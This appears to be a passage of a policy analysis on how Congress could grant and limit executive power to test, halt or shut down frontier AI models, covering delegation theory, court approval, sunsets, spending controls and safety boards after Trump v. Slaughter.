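Trump had little reason to give Congress a role in preventing catastrophes that he considered imaginary. This is probably the simplest explanation for the White House's refusal. It also fits Johnson's refusal, and it doesn't assume that either man distrusted anyone.

There was disagreement within the parties as well as between them. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted heavier regulation than Republicans but that lawmakers in both parties were "all over the map". On the left, Wimbish and Dayen mocked the alarm and argued for using existing laws. This was close to Trump's position, but they wanted those laws used against technology companies.

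Although Trump objected to new rules, his administration had treated a bypass of one model's safeguards as a national security emergency in June, and he signed a pledge on controlling AI models two weeks after calling talk of an AI takeover a hoax. He seems to take hacking and foreign espionage seriously but dismiss the idea that AI might escape human control. He might therefore have been more likely to accept a bill confined to cyberattacks and weapons than one aimed at catastrophic risk in general. Cruz described his bill in nearly those terms, as covering biological and nuclear threats, but Trump's objection was broad enough to apply to it.

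### What more trust would have changed

The House would probably have done nothing in September even if every member of Congress had trusted the commerce secretary to use new powers fairly and Trump had trusted Congress not to weaken him. Johnson controlled the House schedule and thought the industry could regulate itself. With that trust, Kennedy's kill switch might have been under government control. Cruz would have had one fewer objection to Warner's effort, but he would still have wanted preemption and a committee process.

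More trust would have helped the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks the most. The negotiators had already accepted, at least as a basis for discussion, that the government might block a dangerous model and that some state laws would be preempted. Much of what they had not settled was how far the executive's power should go and who would check it. With more trust, they could have left some of those details to the Commerce Department and published a bill. The bill would still have had to pass Johnson's House and get either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

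## How can Congress grant power over AI to an executive it does not trust?

Congress can attach conditions to any power it grants, including when officials may use it, who else must agree and when it ends. These conditions work fairly well against officials who want to misuse a power, but much less well against officials who do not want to use it.

The June export controls on Anthropic led to demands for conditions like these. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access to new models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Rozenshtein argued that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process".

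### When delegation is worth the risk

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can write a detailed policy itself, without knowing how conditions will change, or hand the decision to officials who know more but have different goals.

In the simplest model, Congress wants outcome 0 and the executive wants outcome d. If Congress fixes a rule in advance, a random shock with mean zero and variance σ² pushes the result off target. If it delegates, officials see the shock, correct for it and deliver d. Losses are squared, so a miss of four weeks is sixteen times as bad as a miss of one. Congress's expected losses are:

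Fixed rule: σ²
Delegation: d²

Congress therefore gains by delegating only if σ² exceeds d².

Suppose Congress is deciding how long the government should test a new model before release. The right period will turn out to be three weeks for half of models and nine weeks for the rest. A fixed rule of six weeks is always off by three weeks, so σ² = 9. Officials can tell the models apart, but they always allow two weeks less than Congress would like, so d² = 4. Congress should delegate because d² is smaller than σ².

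If the right period is instead always five or seven weeks, the six-week rule is off by only one week, so σ² = 1. Delegating to the same officials still gives Congress a loss of 4, so Congress should write six weeks into the statute.

Congress can also delegate within limits. In the first case, it could let officials choose any period of at least three weeks. For the simpler models, officials would prefer one week but would have to choose three, which is the right length. For the others, they would choose seven, which is two weeks off. The average loss is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, lower than under either a fixed rule or full delegation.

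AI changes quickly, which increases uncertainty (σ²) and favours delegation. But Trump has called the danger of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so the policy distance between him and Congress (d) is also large on that subject, which favours delegating less. Epstein and O'Halloran examined more than 250 major postwar laws and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when different parties controlled the two branches. Different parties will control them from January 2027, because Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections.

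The model treats d as known, but a statute usually outlasts the president who signs it. If future presidents are equally likely to want tests four weeks too short or four weeks too long, the average disagreement is zero, yet Congress loses 16 either way. A single number also cannot represent favouritism, because an official who is harsh to one developer and lenient to its rival may be right on average. The model also assumes that officials will learn what they need to know and act on it, which is doubtful for a testing centre with a $10 million budget.

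The most serious omission is that refusing to delegate does not give Congress a fixed rule. The executive still has its powers under existing statutes, including the one used for the June letter. A legislator who votes against a carefully limited power to block models may leave a less limited power in place.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained in 1987 why Congress should settle the procedure before it grants a power. Punishing officials afterwards is difficult because Congress needs a new statute to reverse an agency's decision, and the president can veto it. Procedures can require officials to reveal their plans early enough for affected groups to raise the alarm. They can also favour one side. For example, a law that makes the developer prove a model is safe will stop more models than one that makes the government prove it is dangerous, even if the same officials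 apply both.

### The tools, and how each can fail

A numerical threshold in the statute gives officials the least discretion. If a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the commerce secretary cannot add a smaller model from a company the president dislikes. But the number will become outdated as developers build more capable models with less computation. Senator Mark Warner's earlier bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), instead covers models that perform well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk. This definition will last longer, but officials must decide which models meet it. As a compromise, Congress could set a number and let an agency adjust it within fixed limits.

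If Congress sets deadlines for an agency, someone must be able to enforce them. Courts can order an agency to take an action it has unlawfully delayed, but the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the action must be a specific step the law requires. A judge could order the Commerce Department to publish a required testing standard, but not to fulfill a general duty to keep the public safe. Anyone who sues must also show a concrete injury, which is hard if the feared catastrophe has not happened. Congress can avoid some of these problems by writing a default into the law that applies if the agency misses its deadline. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste and banned the burial of untreated waste if the agency missed its deadlines. This gave companies a reason to want the standards on time. An AI statute could similarly apply California's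 reporting rules nationwide until the Commerce Department finished its own.

Requiring a judge's approval before officials act lets an outsider examine their evidence. Since 1978 a special court has approved electronic surveillance of suspected foreign agents in the United States. In an emergency the attorney general can authorise the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. The court normally hears only from the government and has approved the vast majority of applications. An AI developer could defend itself better than a surveillance target can, because it would know about the case and could send its own experts.

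Published reasons make favouritism easier to detect, since anyone can compare the explanations given in different cases. Judges can also test them. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the commerce secretary's stated reason for it was contrived. The main difficulty with AI is that the evidence may be classified. Congress could require the executive to publish a summary and send the full explanation to the congressional intelligence committees. Without such a requirement, members can only ask, as Warner and four other Democratic senators did in August when they wrote to the administration about its standards for judging models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) called those standards "opaque".

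A right of appeal can be nearly useless if the order stays in force for months while judges defer to the government. The statute should therefore specify who has to prove what, how soon the court must rule, and whether the developer can sell the model in the meantime. It should also expressly allow ordinary judicial review, which the Export Control Reform Act mostly excludes. The June controls ended before any judge ruled on them. If Congress let companies claim compensation for lost sales, a court could still decide a similar case after officials withdrew the order, because the claim for money would remain.

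Sunset dates let either chamber of Congress end a power without overriding a president's veto. If a power expires after three years, a chamber can decline to renew it. The Defense Production Act shows the drawbacks, since Congress has renewed it through a series of short extensions and has sometimes let useful powers lapse. An AI bill also needs the same expiration date for its federal safety duty and its clause blocking state laws. If the duty expired first, the public could end up with neither federal nor state protection.

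Congress can use its control over spending to stop an activity more easily than to start one. It could forbid the Commerce Department to spend money on blocking a model without a judge's approval. But when Congress wants money spent, the president can delay it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars, lets a president delay spending for 45 days of congressional session while asking Congress to cancel it. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. In August 2025 Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended. The next month, the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit by aid groups continued. It found that the government had made a strong enough case that the 1974 act barred that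 kind of suit.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could face the same problem. According to FedScoop, the House draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. But an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later, and if Congress does, the president might still withhold it.

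Required reports are the easiest check for Congress to impose, but probably also the easiest for the executive to ignore. They work better if the executive must report to keep using the power. For example, an order blocking a model could lapse after seven days unless the secretary had sent Congress the reasons. A missing report can also help a company in court. Judge Rita Lin counted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's failure to explain himself to Congress among the faults in one of his designations of Anthropic.

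### Congress may not keep a veto for itself

The Supreme Court ruled out the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress therefore cannot give the secretary power to block a model while letting the House or Senate alone overrule the decision, a simpler arrangement that legislators who distrust the executive might prefer.

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but a statute allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such decisions, and in 1975 the House reversed this one. The Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. It held that the House's vote was a legislative act because it changed his legal rights, and that legislative acts must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. A reversal passed by both chambers but not sent to the president is invalid for the same reason.

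The *Chadha* ruling moved power towards presidents. Congress had given itself the power to end national emergencies without the president's signature. After the ruling, it replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

Congress can still require officials to report a decision and wait before it takes effect, which gives members time to pass a law against it. It can also make a temporary order expire unless Congress passes a law to extend it. The second option is much stronger because the order ends if Congress does nothing. But it would be a poor way to control a dangerous model, since Congress might be in recess or divided when the order expired.

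### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for a safety board

For decades, Congress tried to limit the president's control over some agencies by having them run by several members with fixed terms, whom the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*.

In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The commission exercises that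 power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in court.

An AI safety board that did any of these things would almost certainly be in the same position. Even if Congress gave its members seven-year terms, the president could fire them at any time.

The ruling has limits. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history, but an AI regulator has no comparable history. The *Slaughter* majority also left open the status of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, and recognised that some bodies only investigate and inform. Congress might therefore be able to protect the jobs of people who test models and report the results, as long as someone else decides whether to block a model. That would help with one of the disputes in the Senate talks, which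 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described as a fight over who runs the safety tests.

In an interview before the ruling, quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter argued that independence lets commissions decide "on the merits, about the facts". James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, replied that every agency must belong to one of the three branches of government. His argument has now prevailed for regulatory agencies, but under it Congress could still place a testing body in the legislative branch, like the auditors at the Government Accountability Office.

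The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other ways Congress could limit a president's control of a board, including requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a bare majority of votes. If a five-member board had two members from the opposition party and needed four votes to block a model, at least one opposition member would have to agree. But the president could fire both and leave their seats empty, so the law would also have to require four votes however many members remained. The president could then stop the board from acting, but could not single-handedly use it against a company.

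When the Court strikes down job protection, it usually leaves the rest of the agency's powers intact. Congress might create a powerful board expecting it to be independent, then find that the president controls it. Congress would then need a new law to take the power back, which the president would probably veto, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*. Congress could prevent this with a clause that ends the board's power to block models if a court removes its members' job protection.

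### Testing the Warner board

After *Slaughter*, the members of the board in Warner's September bill would have little protection if they defied the president. Developers would still owe the early access and incident reports the bill requires even if the president replaced every member, though officials would have to enforce those duties.

Small details can weaken a board further, as in Warner's July bill. Under the Senate text, the commerce secretary and four other agency heads would each choose at least one member of an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, and the secretary would also appoint outside experts. The bill sets no maximum, so the secretary could fill most of the seats. Members would serve three-year terms and elect their own chair. However, a member would have to leave the board if the secretary found that they should not see classified information.

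These faults matter less in the July bill, because its board would design tests and recommend practices without regulating anyone. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release. Congress could not simply give the same board the power to set binding standards, because the Constitution lets Congress assign the appointment of lesser officers only to the president, the courts or the heads of departments. The directors of the NSA and of NIST, who would both choose members, do not head departments.

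The July bill's penalty also gives officials some hidden discretion. A developer that failed to give access would have seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. After that, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without "voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. An official could keep the fines growing by delaying that guidance, and so hold a model off the market even though the bill creates no formal licence.

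### What could "independent judges" do?

Senator Ted Cruz objected to Warner's bill and said he wanted a role for "independent judges", Roll Call reported. The president cannot fire federal judges, a protection that board members can no longer count on. But courts can only decide disputes between parties. A judge could decide whether the government had enough evidence to block a particular model, but could not write testing standards for the industry or open an investigation when officials ignored a warning.

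Cruz's proposal therefore addresses the fear that officials will punish a disfavoured company, but not the fear that they will neglect a real danger. Judges employed by the Commerce Department would not solve the first problem, because *Slaughter* casts doubt on their independence from the president.

The bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would prioritize speed by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control over a model. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department's cybersecurity agency would define which models and incidents qualify, so protection against misuse of the shutdown power would depend heavily on its rules.

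| Design | Protection against misuse | Protection against neglect | Speed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's September board | Moderate; the president can replace members | Developers owe access and reports, but officials must enforce this | Depends on the board's voting rules |
| Judge approves first | Strong | None; officials must apply | Hours at best, days if both sides present evidence |
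| Official blocks at once, developer appeals | Weak until the court rules | None; officials must act | Immediate |
| Lieu-Moran shutdown order | Depends on the agency's rules | Developers must build a working off switch | Immediate |
| Temporary order, then a judge | Weak at first, then strong | None; officials must act | Immediate |

The last design offers the best balance for stopping a model. Under a similar design in food law, federal inspectors can detain suspect food for up to 30 days while the government asks a court to let it seize the goods. The period would need to be shorter for an AI model, because a company can lose customers to a rival within days.

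Congress could let the secretary halt a model for 72 hours by signing a written finding, and let only a judge extend the halt. If that law had applied to the order that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government would have had to persuade a judge to extend the halt by the same time on Monday. The judge could have heard from both Amazon's researchers and Anthropic. Instead, the controls lasted 18 days. A 72-hour halt could still damage a small company. Officials might also issue one order after another, so the law would have to require new evidence for a second halt.

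No legal procedure can retrieve a model once copies have spread, so Congress would have to address that danger through duties that apply before release, such as testing the model and protecting its weights.

### Could a president just ignore the law?

Recent experience supports this objection. The TikTok sale-or-ban law took effect on January 19, 2025. The next day, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He then extended the delay several times, and the app stayed available. Congress had written a clear duty with heavy penalties, but only the attorney general could enforce it.

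Congress could let people outside the executive branch enforce the law too. State attorneys general could sue developers that skipped a required test, and customers could sue if they were harmed. Congress might also let licensed private organisations do the testing. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have licensed outside reviewers assess very large developers' safety frameworks. These reviewers would not need a federal testing budget, though an official could still put pressure on them through their licences. NetChoice, a technology industry group, has objected that the auditing and data-sharing rules in the earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk (Roll Call, 2026).

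Tech Policy Press noted that in July the administration itself reportedly considered an "independent regulator" with industry input. After *Slaughter*, Congress would need to ask whom such a body would be independent of, because keeping it separate from the president might leave it dependent on the companies it tested.

Developers could also pay for the tests through fees, as drug companies help pay for reviews of new medicines. This would reduce the need for annual funding, but officials would still have to hire the testers and spend the money.

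A second reply is that presidents do not usually ignore an entire law. The government appears to have largely obeyed the March injunction in Anthropic's California case, although it kept looking for other legal routes. A company that wants to keep selling its model can sue the same day officials exceed their powers, but the public has no equally quick remedy when officials do nothing. The objection is therefore much stronger for neglect than for misuse of power.

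Congress could reduce the danger of neglect by preempting state safety laws only while the federal testing programme was running, with enough staff and published results. If the president deprived the programme of resources, the state laws would apply again and developers would lose the single national standard they wanted, which would give them a reason to lobby for the programme's funding. A court or the Government Accountability Office would have to judge whether the programme was working, because officials could not be trusted to report their own failure.

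Trump would still have to sign a bill containing any of these designs unless Congress could override his veto. Congress might make agreement easier by delaying the strongest powers until after the January 2029 presidential inauguration, because neither party knows who will hold them then. But several generations of frontier models would be released before those powers took effect.
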